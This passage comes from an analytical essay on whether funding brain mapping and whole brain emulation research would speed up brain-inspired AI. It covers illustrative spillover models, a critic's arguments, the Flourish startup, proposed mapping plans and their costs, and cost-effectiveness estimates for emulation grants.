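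His estimates also suggest that AI developers wouldn't need the simulators. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly the capacity of one high-end gaming graphics card from 2022, would be more than enough to run the brain's algorithms efficiently. The event-driven simulation needs about 3,200 times as much. Developers would have to pay for thousands of processors to imitate a single person unless they understood the algorithms, in which case they would write them directly for ordinary chips.

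## Whether one component can advance without helping the others

A component that is almost useless to AI developers by itself can still make a more useful one easier to develop. For example, a map of the cortex doesn't contain a learning rule, but a theorist could use it to test a guess about how the cortex learns. If the test leads to a working algorithm, part of the resulting speed-up in AI is due to the map.

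### A model with two inputs

A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. It treats progress as the product of two inputs, data (*D*) and theory (*T*):

- Emulation progress = *D*^0.6 × *T*^0.4
- Brain-inspired AI progress = *D*^0.2 × *T*^0.8

The exponents reflect a guess that emulation depends more on data and brain-inspired AI more on theory. Doubling the data multiplies emulation progress by 2^0.6, a gain of 52%, and AI progress by 2^0.2, a gain of 15%. Doubling the theory gives gains of 32% for emulation and 74% for AI. A funder who wants emulation without faster AI should therefore pay for data, though this would still speed up AI somewhat. Doubling the data also makes any later improvement in theory add 15% more to AI progress than it otherwise would.

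The size of the spillover depends on how heavily brain-inspired AI relies on data:

| Exponents for AI (data, theory) | AI gain from doubling data | AI gain from doubling theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.95 | 4% | 93% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 15% | 74% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 32% | 52% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 52% | 32% |

Emulation gains 52% from doubled data in every row. The top row fits Byrnes's view that maps of the cortex show little about how it learns. The bottom row would be more accurate if companies could train AI directly on brain data, as Gwern proposed. AI would then gain as much from the data as emulation does, so paying only for data would give emulation no advantage.

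All these figures hold theory fixed while data doubles, which is unrealistic because theorists use data. Suppose that doubling the data leads theorists to produce 20% more theory. With the original exponents, emulation then gains 63% and AI gains 33%, more than twice the 15% it gained before. The data still helps emulation more, and would do so unless the theory doubled too, in which case emulation and AI progress would both double. A funder who cares about emulation's gain relative to AI's can therefore tolerate a fairly strong link between data and theory, but one who worries about the absolute spillover to AI can't.

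### Data that waits for theory

In the model above, extra data always helps a little, even with almost no theory. It may be more realistic to treat each input as useless without enough of the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that brain-inspired AI needs 10 units of data and 15 of theory, while emulation needs 100 of data and 20 of theory. The world starts with 4 units of data and 5 of theory, and a large scanning project then raises the data to 100.

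The scan enables neither technology at first, because both still lack theory. Once theory reaches 15, developers can build brain-inspired AI immediately, whereas without the scan they would also have needed six more units of data. The scan's spillover is the time they would have spent waiting for that data, which might be several years. This speedup would appear long after the scan was finished, so anyone who looked for effects on AI in the meantime would find none and might conclude that the scan was harmless.

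If the world had started with 12 units of data instead of 4, the scan would not have made brain-inspired AI arrive any sooner, because developers would already have had enough data. In both cases, after the scan, emulation needs only five more units of theory than brain-inspired AI does. This small gap is the main appeal of collecting data early for someone who wants emulation to arrive soon after AI, or before AI has spread widely.

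A lot therefore depends on whether AI developers already have enough data about the cortex. Byrnes thinks they do. Critics of emulation research are less sure, and some doubt that anyone can, in practice, advance one component without helping the others.

### The case that emulation research is harmful by default

The critic who debated reward theory with Byrnes set out the most detailed version of this case in 2026. The critic does not object to emulations themselves. An emulated person could increase their own intelligence and perhaps stop other AI from killing everyone, and the critic thinks this could justify considerable risk. The objection is to what happens before anyone gets that far. The argument has four premises:

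1. Nobody can emulate a whole brain without first learning to emulate parts or aspects of one.
2. AI developers could use these partial emulations to make AI more capable.
3. What an emulation project learns will spread to AI developers.
4. Most emulation projects will stop partway.

The critic concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be bad for the world, but that solving nearly all of them would be very good.

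A partial brain emulation is a working model of some part or aspect of a brain, or the knowledge needed to make one. It doesn't have to speak or think, and the critic counts even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Such partial results seem unavoidable because some features of the brain are much easier to measure than others. The surface of the cortex is easier to reach than the brainstem, common cells are easier to study than rare ones, and a spike takes milliseconds while changes in gene activity can take days. Work on worms, flies and mice has produced partial results at every stage. The critic imagines a scanning method that would avoid them by producing no data for the first 95% of a project and all of it at the end, but no real project has worked that way.

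The definition is so broad, however, that a partial emulation need not be useful to AI developers. An accurate model of how a neuron responds to its inputs would qualify, but would probably do little for mainstream AI. The critic is mainly concerned with the aspects of the brain that make people intelligent. A project must reproduce those to finish, but it could do so early or late. If researchers work out the learning rules last, AI developers will have little time to exploit them before the emulation is complete.

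The emulation plan itself gives the critic's second premise its best support. Supporters hope that an emulated person could do something important that AI can't yet do, since otherwise there would be little reason to build one. A successful project would put that ability into a computer, where an AI company could copy it, enlarge it and train it for other purposes. One commenter replied that an emulated mouse would not become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran, but the critic was worried about what another group could make out of the mouse's cortex.

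The same commenter argued that leaks hardly matter because AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway. The commenter expected these companies to reach superintelligence first unless governments ban AI research, and gave emulation less than a 5% chance of competing with them in a free market. If governments do ban AI research, the commenter would fund emulation. The critic answered that emulation research would undermine the ban because it would amount to a search for new AI algorithms. The critic is right about this case, because leaks do the most harm when other routes to AI are closed. That is also when emulation has the best chance of arriving in time to matter.

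The critic expects knowledge from an emulation project to spread, partly because people change jobs, and cites AI safety research as a precedent. Much of that research was meant to make AI safer, but the critic thinks the parts about how intelligent systems work also sped up AI once researchers shared them.

### How often projects stop partway, and where

The fourth premise is very plausible. The critic expects a human emulation to be by far the most complex thing people have ever made, and the standard for safety is high. An emulation that lacked some part of ordinary human concern for others might be intelligent but unsafe to run. A project therefore has to get almost everything right, which researchers haven't yet managed for a worm.

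A project that stops very early does little harm, so the expected harm depends on where projects stop. Nobody has good estimates of how often they stop at each stage, but suppose, for illustration, that 10% of projects finish, 30% stop after producing something AI developers want, and 60% stop before that. The projects that finish also produce something AI developers want along the way, so 40% of projects cause the harm and 10% bring the benefit. Funding such a project is worthwhile only if a finished emulation would do more than four times as much good as helping AI developers would do harm. If only 5% of projects stopped in the harmful range and 10% still finished, the benefit would have to be more than one and a half times the harm.

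Readers of the critic's essay disagreed about how large the benefit would be. One thought the critic too optimistic, because an emulated person who kept increasing their own intelligence would become far more powerful than everyone else, and very powerful people have rarely treated the powerless well. Another thought emulation had an advantage over most plans for making AI safe, because people of ordinary ability can check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse. Such checks would help a project notice its mistakes sooner and make it more likely to finish.

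### Secrecy, blind copying and leaving out learning

The most obvious way for an emulation project to avoid speeding up brain-inspired AI is to work in secret until the emulation is complete. The critic thinks this is implausible because the project would take many years and face many practical difficulties. Even the MICrONS map needed more than 150 researchers, and a human emulation would need many more, any of whom could later join an AI company.

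Secrecy would only have to last from the first discovery that AI developers could use until the emulation was finished. A company might manage that for two years but probably not for fifteen. Learning rules would most need to be kept secret, but they would also be the hardest component to protect. One person could remember a learning rule but not 200 billion gigabytes of brain images.

A project could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, which the critic accepts is possible in principle. With a perfect scanner and an enormous computer, someone could record and simulate every atom in a brain, then destroy the results if the simulation failed. But any realistic project would have to take shortcuts, such as testing models of small circuits and using machine learning to estimate what it couldn't measure. A project that could copy a whole brain would probably have been able to copy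 a patch of cortex well before that.

The commenter who discussed the mouse made the good objection that AI researchers can already inspect every value inside a language model, yet this has not given them a theory of how it thinks. A complete copy of a brain might be just as hard to interpret. That would make blind copying safer than the critic suggests, but only if companies need to understand a patch of cortex before they can use it. They wouldn't need a theory if they could get better performance by making the patch larger and training it. Byrnes expects such a model to break when people change it, but nobody has a model of cortex good enough to test this.

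Some supporters of brain emulation would leave out learning. They argue that large brains do all their important computing with fast electrical signals, so an emulation could ignore the slower molecular changes that carry the most dangerous algorithms. A critic replies that such a copy might behave correctly for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, let alone ten days, and that it couldn't form new concepts or long-term memories. The critic compares its usefulness to that of the modern language models people already have.

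This probably understates what the copy could do. People with severe amnesia can't form new lasting memories of events, but they can still hold a conversation and solve problems. However, their synapses still change over seconds and minutes, and they can often learn new skills. Nobody knows how much of this capacity to change a copy could lose and still think.

One commenter suggested that large networks trained on brain recordings, perhaps from new ultrasound methods, might imitate a person for some number of seconds. Many such copies could work together in a hierarchy, each passing parts of its problem to others. The critic asked whether a hierarchy of 30-second copies could save the world within five years, and what it could do that a current AI running for longer could not. The critic said a convincing answer might change the overall judgment of connectome-based emulation research, because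 that research seemed somewhat safer than training on recordings and more likely to produce a 30-second copy.

### What the critic concedes about connectomics

Byrnes mostly agrees with the critic about whole projects. If somebody announced an emulation project without further details, he would guess it was harmful, though he would want to ask questions first. But he objects to the argument's general form. He would rather ask what a particular activity makes possible than whether it counts as a partial emulation, and he thinks mapping the wiring of whole brains is both part of emulation research and good for the world.

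The critic wrote about projects that aim at a complete emulation to avoid judging which kinds of research contribute most to AI. The argument is that any project that succeeded would have passed through something dangerous, whichever component it came from. It is not mainly about projects that do only connectomics, which could not produce an emulation by themselves. The critic doesn't know whether those projects would make AI more capable and is slightly inclined to believe Byrnes that they do more good than harm. The argument therefore can't rank the components, and it gives a funder no reason to treat work on microscopes the same as work on learning rules.

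The critic's concession doesn't extend to publishing the data. Asked about mapping a mouse brain to help with AI safety, the critic said that publishing a connectome would probably make it significantly easier for somebody to build a partial emulation, and that this would be bad. A project that does only connectomics can be harmless at the time and still provide data for a more dangerous project later, as the scan did in the model with 100 units of data.

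Byrnes answers that AI developers have had the relevant data about the cortex for a long time. A large mapping project has to measure the whole brain in the same way, so it is very unlikely to measure anything about a small column of cortex that some laboratory hasn't already measured on a modest grant. Published atlases also show which genes are active in each cell type in the mouse cortex, and in principle these reveal much of the molecular detail that a wiring map lacks. In terms of the model, the world already has more than 10 units of data, and brain-inspired AI lacks only theory.

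Byrnes is probably right that most of the individual facts are available for the mouse. But MICrONS still found something new about how inhibitory neurons choose their partners, and a single complete dataset is easier to use than facts scattered across thousands of papers about different animals and different patches of tissue. The critic also suggests that human cortex might differ enough from mouse cortex for studying it to yield new ideas. Byrnes's argument is weaker for human cortex because human tissue is much scarcer.

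Another reader, interested in emulation as a way to revive people whose brains have been preserved, doubted that connectomics would do much for either capabilities or alignment, because other kinds of AI are advancing so quickly. Byrnes's own schedule partly supports this. He hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040, or after 2050 if money is short, and expects researchers to need years to make sense of it. Unless AI progress slows, a map finished in 2040 would probably come too late to affect when powerful AI arrives.

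Byrnes and the critic disagree about how likely a long delay to powerful AI is and what it would be worth. The critic thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay powerful AI substantially. The critic would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years, but called these numbers rough and possibly unfair to Byrnes. Byrnes thinks a long delay is very unlikely because it would require controlling basic research worldwide. He would accept a small risk of speeding up AI in exchange for a good chance of learning something important about human motives.

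The critic also doubts that funders can recognize work that would add a lot of safety for a little acceleration, since many people have promised this and delivered the reverse. Byrnes called this an overreaction and noted that a theoretical paper the critic had co-written would fail such a strict test. The critic agreed that the paper probably shouldn't have been published, but they didn't settle the broader disagreement.

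### Flourish and the demand for brain data

The company Flourish wants to collect data about real neurons to design better AI. Its plan is the strongest challenge to the hope that brain data will go unused until it is needed for emulation. The critic quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists, who hopes the data will help them discover the brain's "core algorithm", and adds that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and a similar amount of funding.

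The AI startup Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, about what the first mouse connectome might cost. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, investors valued the company at $2.5 billion and Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, founded Flourish in 2025. They plan to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that many neuroscientists regard as a basic unit of the cortex. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

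Flourish has shown very little so far. In June 2026 it was planning a continuously learning model for consumer devices, negotiating with a chipmaker over a processor to run it, and developing a memory system to reduce the data needed for training. Each would address a weakness of current AI, but these were plans, and none is evidence that brain data has helped.

The most relevant published work is the 2025 study that used a fly larva's wiring to play chess. Catalio's *Our Team* lists one co-author, Joshua Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins University, as a co-founder of Flourish. The work took place at Johns Hopkins and another company, Pomegranate Intelligence. The study can't show that the fly's wiring helped, but Yu and colleagues hope to repeat the approach with larger connectomes, eventually including the human one, to build more capable AI. An emulation project that published a human connectome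 would give them the wiring data they want.

The size of the investment is also weak evidence that the approach works. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main investors, and Vogelstein at Catalio, which also invested. Both firms therefore knew the founders well, which may have given them better information or just made them more enthusiastic.

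Flourish does change what MICrONS appears to have contributed to AI. Simplify's *Flourish AI* reproduces a report in which a co-founder of Catalio traces the company's concept to MICrONS, which Vogelstein's brother Jacob conceived and led. An investor has reasons to claim a distinguished origin for a new company. But if the account is accurate, this public mapping program helped to create a well-funded company that is looking for a new AI method, even though the program produced no clear one itself. In that case, the benefit to AI came through people and their ambitions, and someone looking only for algorithms in the map would miss it.

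A company like Flourish makes sure that somebody will look for AI designs in any new map of the cortex. But it may also collect similar data itself, which reduces how much an emulation project's data would speed up AI. Suppose Flourish would need two years to image enough cortical columns, and an emulation project publishes equivalent images now. If Flourish already has the theory to make use of them, the project saves it two years. If Flourish needs five years to develop the theory, it would have had its own images by then, so the project saves it some money but no time.

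Flourish's plan also conflicts with Byrnes's view that small laboratories measured everything important about cortical columns long ago. If he is right, new electron microscopes are a poor way to look for the cortex's algorithm. He would have underestimated how much data AI developers still lack if the microscopes turned out to be essential. A success by Flourish would not settle the disagreement unless its researchers could say which measurements they had needed.

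The critic concludes that racing to complete an emulation might be reasonable if Flourish or a similar group had already worked out the brain's important algorithms but had not yet turned them into powerful AI, because an emulation project would then have little left to reveal. But outsiders would have to find out in time, and a company with a valuable algorithm would have good reasons to keep it secret.

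### AI systems that do research on stored data

Theory has been scarce partly because there are few theorists. If AI systems could do much of their work, data that had gone unused for years might quickly become useful. In the original two-input model, ten times as much theory with no new data multiplies emulation progress by 2.5 and brain-inspired AI progress by 6.3.

Researchers outside the mapping projects already use the stored data. The fly larva's wiring diagram was published in 2023, and Yu and colleagues had used it to play chess by 2025. One of Li and colleagues' fly-inspired image networks classifies handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy and has about 80,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as ResNet18. AI tools also help with the research. Cho and colleagues, who trained a network with a fly's wiring to add, used OpenAI's tools to develop and review the program that generated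 their artificial data. This saved routine labor, but the idea of comparing the fly's wiring with rewired controls did not require AI.

Jain and Lichtman expect AI to do much more. They argue that evolution has left brains too complicated for people to explain by hand with a simple model, as decades of work on the roundworm suggest. They propose instead that researchers understand a circuit if they can simulate its activity, predict what happens when they silence a neuron or cut a connection, and generate realistic artificial wiring, all of which AI could help them do.

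Understanding in this sense would help emulation more directly than AI development. A network that predicts what a patch of cortex will do is close to what an emulation needs, but it might be as hard to interpret as the cortex itself, and an AI developer would still have to find the learning rule inside it. Jain and Lichtman also hope for findings a developer could use. They suggest comparing wiring across species, ages and kinds of learning to find common solutions, and looking in the cortex for circuits that work like the attention mechanism in transformers. They expect such findings to inspire better AI. Jain leads the connectomics team at Google, which has both the maps and the AI to try this.

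No AI system, however capable, can answer every question from stored data. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 possible learning rules and the stored data rules out 960. An emulation project would still need new experiments on living brains to find out which of the remaining 40 the brain uses. An AI developer can train a network with each of the 40 and keep whichever works best, even if no brain has ever used it. Training the networks might take days, while the brain experiments could take years. Making theories easier to produce would therefore tend to help brain-inspired AI first.

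On the other hand, an AI system that could find the cortex's learning rule in old data might also be able to invent an equally good rule without that data. Brain data would then only narrow the search. The data would affect AI most if systems were good at recognizing a useful rule but poor at inventing one, and nobody knows whether that will happen or how long it would last.

As theory becomes easier to produce, data is also more likely to become the limiting factor. If AI systems quickly supplied all the theory that brain-inspired AI needed, anyone who still lacked data would have to wait for it, and a new map of the cortex would have much more spillover than it would today. Nobody can withdraw a map once others have copied it, so a funder who publishes one in 2027 has to consider how people might use it with the AI of 2032.

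This consideration applies less to maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Automated research could help interpret these maps too, but it would give AI companies little reason to race each other to use the reward circuits in them. A company can quickly measure whether a new learning rule makes a model more capable, but it has no comparable test for whether a new reward circuit makes a model kind.

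## Proposals to fund only the low-spillover components

A funder who wants emulation but fears faster AI could pay for maps of the brain's reward circuits and leave research on learning rules alone. Several people have proposed policies of this kind since 2023, and Eth's argument for neural probes was an earlier version. Such a policy depends on four assumptions:

- Funders can tell in advance which components a project will advance.
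- The components they choose have a low spillover ratio.
- The money pays for work that would not otherwise have happened so soon.
- Faster emulation, or knowledge that researchers gain on the way to it, arrives in time to matter.

These proposals assume that funding low-spillover work won't free up other funders' money for high-spillover work. Suppose a foundation spends $30 million on a mouse connectome that a government agency would have funded two years later. The map arrives two years sooner, and the agency has $30 million to spend on something else. If the agency spends it on studying how the cortex learns, the foundation has indirectly paid for research it wanted to avoid funding.

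### What Byrnes would fund

Byrnes wants connectomics to become cheap enough for researchers to map whole brains routinely, mainly because of what he expects them to find in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A map could show them which groups of neurons in those regions to study in detail first. He would give up 20 fMRI papers for one paper that traces connections between neurons.

In 2023 Byrnes recommended two organizations that were hiring and raising money, E11 Bio and Eon Systems. Eon planned to map a brain and simulate it. Byrnes doubted that the simulation would work but supported Eon because he wanted the map. He pointed out that outsiders can check a plan for microscopes, tissue preparation and image processing, whereas experts disagree about what a simulation needs. That is a good reason to think funders can judge mapping projects better than most emulation research. But an unrestricted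 donation to a company like Eon pays for both kinds of work, so a funder who wanted only the map would have to say so in the grant.

### A plan to map five brains

The most detailed proposal is *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne wrote for IFP, a Washington think tank. They ask Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. The money would go to a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit that hires full-time scientists and engineers to build one thing and then closes. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which creates such organizations, and Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio.

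About $50 million of the $150 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest would cover staff, supplies and computing. The organization would map a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing them should help researchers separate the reward circuits that mammals share from those that vary with social behavior.

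| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and images of a 10-cubic-millimeter pilot sample |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, with cell types and major neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event where alignment researchers search the maps for steering circuits |
| 5 | Final datasets, access to the equipment for outside users, and a workshop with government agencies on medical and neuromorphic uses |

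The budget works out at $30 million per brain, a very optimistic price that Marblestone and Payne expect new technology to make possible. Balwit cites an estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that one mouse connectome would cost $10 billion and take about 15 years. E11 Bio says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost with existing methods. Even if software did all the proofreading for free, the remaining 5% would be $500 million, so imaging and everything else would also have to become much cheaper.

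The plan only partly fits a low-spillover policy. Marblestone and Payne want AI safety researchers to use the maps when designing rewards for AI, and expect drug developers to use them too. But the maps would include each animal's whole cortex, and anyone could download them. Marblestone and Payne also count some spillover as a benefit. They offer the wiring as a template for energy-efficient neuromorphic chips and hope to train students in brain-inspired AI engineering.

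A stricter funder could pay for tracing and proofreading only in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and keep the images of the cortex private. Researchers would still have to follow some fibers into other regions to see what the reward circuits control. Secrecy would also remove much of the medical value, which would make the project hard for a public agency to justify.

Marblestone and Payne argue that companies won't pay for an open map because none could capture enough of the benefit, and that university laboratories can't commit dozens of engineers to one five-year goal. Flourish's $500 million shows that investors will pay for brain data when they hope to profit from the cortex's algorithms. They have much less reason to pay for maps of the hypothalamus, so a donor's money is more likely to make a difference there. Byrnes, who had some role in Marblestone and Payne's essay, says that a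 White House document on funding priorities cited it, but this doesn't mean Congress will provide the money.

### The Foresight workshops

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) makes the general case for speeding up emulation so that human-like software exists by the time AI becomes dangerous. The strategy works only if AGI is not about to arrive, a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and the effort would not create other risks. The institute reports that earlier discussions had reached no consensus on whether emulation research might advance AI without making it safer.

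The roughly thirty researchers at the workshop voted for the projects they found most promising, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First prize went to a survey of methods for imaging preserved brain tissue, which has about as little spillover as emulation research can have. Second prize went to a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons, and third to a study of how brain-computer interfaces might help with AI safety.

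*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports ballpark cost estimates from the following year's workshop. Participants thought a detailed human emulation would take about 10 years and $2–4 billion. One group estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $30–400 million. A "lo-fi" mouse emulation, a network trained on recordings and behavior, would take only about four years and $20 million. Foresight announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse emulation and proposed a $20 million program of grants and prizes for emulation of all kinds.

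Lo-fi emulation is attractive because it is cheap and might be ready soon, but it is a poor choice for avoiding spillover because it relies on machine learning to fill in whatever researchers don't understand. The workshop's group on detailed emulation considered its own approach safer. But when workshop participants compared risks, they listed the possible influence of unfinished emulations on AGI as a risk of detailed emulation and listed nothing similar for lo-fi emulation.

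Foresight has therefore supported emulation in general, including parts that a low-spillover policy would exclude. Its grantees include Logan Collins, who is developing a fast X-ray method for imaging expanded brain tissue, and Catalin Mitelut, who uses machine learning to model rodent behavior. A funder who wanted to support only low-spillover work would probably fund Collins but hesitate to fund Mitelut.

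### davidad's uploading plan

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a much larger plan at the 2023 workshop. With unlimited funding, he thought it might produce human emulations before 2040. He worked out the price in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue with Anders Sandberg, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and a LessWrong member called jacobjacob:

1. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimeters. Expanding it 11-fold in each direction would bring it to about 1.9 cubic meters.
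2. A light-sheet microscope can image about 10,000 cubic micrometers per second, so the job would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds on one microscope, or about 6 million years.
3. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

LICONN, which came out two years later, would need only about 900,000 microscope-years. At the same price per microscope, that would reduce the cost to about $18 billion.

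X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, might be cheaper still because they pass through thick tissue. davidad assumed that engineers could make this imaging ten times faster. Then 300 beamlines costing $10 million each could scan the expanded tissue in about ten years, for $3 billion. Without the speedup, the cost would be about $30 billion.

X-ray images show the shapes of cells but can distinguish very few molecular labels. Proteins in a neuron's membrane determine how it responds to signals, and davidad thought there was about a 70% chance that measuring them would be a major obstacle. The X-ray method would work only if researchers could predict the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses. To test this, they would have to label the proteins in small samples from every region of the brain and compare the proteins with the shapes.

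When asked how he would start with $1 billion, davidad listed several focused research organizations. Some would develop tools, including two ways of labeling membrane proteins, a dedicated X-ray beamline and robotic assembly lines for microscopes. Others would grow organoids (small clumps of human neurons) or finish emulating the roundworm. Another would use machine learning to predict neurons' activity from scans of preserved tissue.

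Sandberg's main worry about the plan suggests that a low-spillover funder would find it difficult to pay for the instruments and leave out the machine learning. He feared that researchers would fail to complete the cycle of scanning tissue, simulating it, comparing the simulation with living tissue and improving the scan. Without the simulations, the instrument builders would not know whether they were labeling the right proteins.

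Before the dialogue, jacobjacob and Thiergart asked in writing whether the plan would also speed up brain-inspired AI. They added that powerful AI might arrive too soon for this to matter, and the group never discussed the question.

### Who has paid for what

Much of the money for mapping mammal brains has come from NIH, the US government's medical research agency. The first round of its BRAIN CONNECTS program was expected to provide $150 million over five years, the same amount Marblestone and Payne requested, but split among 11 grants. According to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, the program's goal is a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a less detailed one of the human brain.

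Individual grants are small compared with the cost of a whole map. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant record shows $5.6 million in fiscal year 2024 for an Allen Institute center preparing to map a mouse brain with electron microscopes. The following year, NIH gave the Allen Institute another $2 million, partly to test whether LICONN's 16-fold expansion works on samples larger than a cubic millimeter.

Public funding can also disappear suddenly. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that teams working toward a mouse connectome lost their grants. Harvard promised $250 million of its own money for all the research the cuts had affected. NIH has continued to invite applications. *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, a call with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027, describes a program that should last 10 years.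 In another call from May, NIH (2026) offered about $10 million in the first year for three to six awards.

E11 Bio started in 2021, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*. Deep Tech Week's *E11 Bio* says that philanthropy funds it and estimates that it has 11 to 20 employees. Its February 2026 advertisement for a microscopist, *Scientist, Light Sheet Microscopy* (2026), says that it aims to extend its methods to the whole mouse brain. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a newer project. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, wants to make the same technology available across biology.

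Most of these funders did not aim to limit spillover. NIH funds research to understand the brain and treat its diseases, so it has no reason to prefer the hypothalamus to the cortex. A donor who added $30 million a year to general connectomics would roughly match the first round of BRAIN CONNECTS, and some of that money might replace grants NIH would have made anyway. The money would probably add more if it funded work on regions and molecular labels that NIH's projects neglect.

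### Finishing the map first

Collecting data early is appealing because emulation could then follow soon after brain-inspired AI. If a complete human connectome already existed when theorists worked out how the brain learns, Byrnes would still expect brain-inspired AI to come first, but emulation might arrive at almost the same time. He thinks that with very good secrecy and some luck, there might even be a few years when emulations existed but other brain-like AI did not.

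Byrnes also gives four reasons why emulation might take years longer even with the map finished:

- Computers may run the brain's algorithms best in a form quite different from neurons. AI developers could use that form from the start, but an emulation team would have to translate a person's memories into it and might lose some of them.
- Researchers may understand most parts of the brain long before they understand all of them. AI developers can replace the missing parts with artificial ones, but an emulation team can't.
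- Emulation may need information that the map leaves out. Some scientists think that neurons store memories mainly through changes in gene activity. Byrnes thinks they are wrong but finds a much weaker version possible.
- An adult brain has learned to control a particular body and may adapt badly to a simulated one. People do adapt to paralysis, so this might only cause a delay.

djbinder's memo raises a more basic problem. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovers it should have labeled another protein can't go back and do so. Theory and experiments on smaller animals are what would tell the team which proteins matter, so scanning a person before that work is done makes the mistake more likely. The team could scan somebody else, but it would lose its head start.

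The schedule has also slipped. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that he was "not crazy to hope" for connectomes of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s, though he stressed that this was a weak claim. A software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was hoping for a human connectome in about 2040 or later.

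Cost is the other obstacle. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, nearly 700 times the budget of the five-brain plan. Mapping a vole's brain might reveal something about attachment and would improve the technology, but the map would contain no person's memories. For now, funders at the scale of the five-brain plan can help make a human map cheaper, but they can't have one ready by the time the theory is developed.

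### What $100 million might achieve

djbinder's memo includes a rough estimate of how much good $100 million for emulation research would do if somebody spent it before AGI arrived. djbinder expects emulation to come after AGI and to cost far more to run than other AI. Emulations could therefore reduce the danger only if governments paused AI development for long enough to build and use them.

| Input | Value |
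|---|---|
| Chance that emulations would be useful and the world agrees on a pause | 1% |
| Increase in the chance that emulations arrive before the pause collapses | 0.3% |
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they do | 1,000 basis points |
| Product | 0.03 basis points |

The grant would reduce the risk by about 3 in a million, a rate of 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

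The 0.3% comes from a separate calculation. djbinder assumes that building an emulation would take about 12 months once AGI existed, and that earlier research would save very little of that time. If AGI is five years away, for example, everything the field does before then might save one month. The grant would pay for about 30% of that work, so its share is 0.3 months, or nine days.

Those nine days matter only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed during them. If the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, the increase in the chance of success is roughly:

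0.3 × *h* × e^(−12*h*)

The increase is largest, at 0.9%, when pauses last 12 months on average. If they last two months, it is only 0.04%, because the pause usually collapses long before anyone can build an emulation. If they last ten years, it is about 0.2%, because emulations usually arrive in time anyway. djbinder uses 0.3% because the pause is unlikely to have the ideal length.

The estimate multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The 1% and the 1,000 basis points are judgments with little evidence behind them. The nine-day figure depends on djbinder's view that the slowest step is learning how neurons change with experience, and that this will need AI close to AGI. Someone who thought the grant could save three months would estimate roughly ten times the benefit.

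Cost-effectiveness also depends on the size of the grant. djbinder thinks the first $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, which gives 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. Spending $1 billion would save only about half a month, or 0.05 basis points per billion. On these numbers, djbinder thinks a $10 million grant might be worthwhile but a $1 billion grant would not be.

The estimate does not subtract the harm from faster AI. Elsewhere, djbinder estimates that the same $100 million would bring AI forward by 0.8 days. If bringing AI forward by a year raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points, 0.8 days would raise it by about 3 in a million and cancel the whole benefit. Many people who want emulation for safety reasons would say that a year raises the risk by much more. For them, the grant would be worthwhile only if it funded work with far less spillover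 than average. With a hundredth of the average spillover, the grant would still break even if bringing AI forward by a year raised the risk by 14 percentage points.

The estimate also leaves out what researchers might learn about alignment from partial maps. djbinder acknowledges that any useful findings about reward circuits would come long before a finished emulation, but argues that this makes the emulation unnecessary. For a project like the five-brain plan, those findings are most of the reason to do it. Suppose $100 million of maps had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing knowledge that reduced the risk by one percentage point. The expected benefit would be 0.1 basis points, about three times djbinder's total. Nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 is realistic, but even a chance that small would make alignment a better reason than emulation to pay for the maps.

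### Whether funders can judge the trade-off

The critic of emulation research distrusts funders' judgment partly because grantmakers have believed promises of a lot of safety for a little acceleration and funded work that turned out to be significantly more harmful than promised. The critic compares the situation to a used car lot, where some cars are probably good but a buyer who can't tell which ones should shop elsewhere. Even after studying a proposal closely, the critic would give this history heavy weight.

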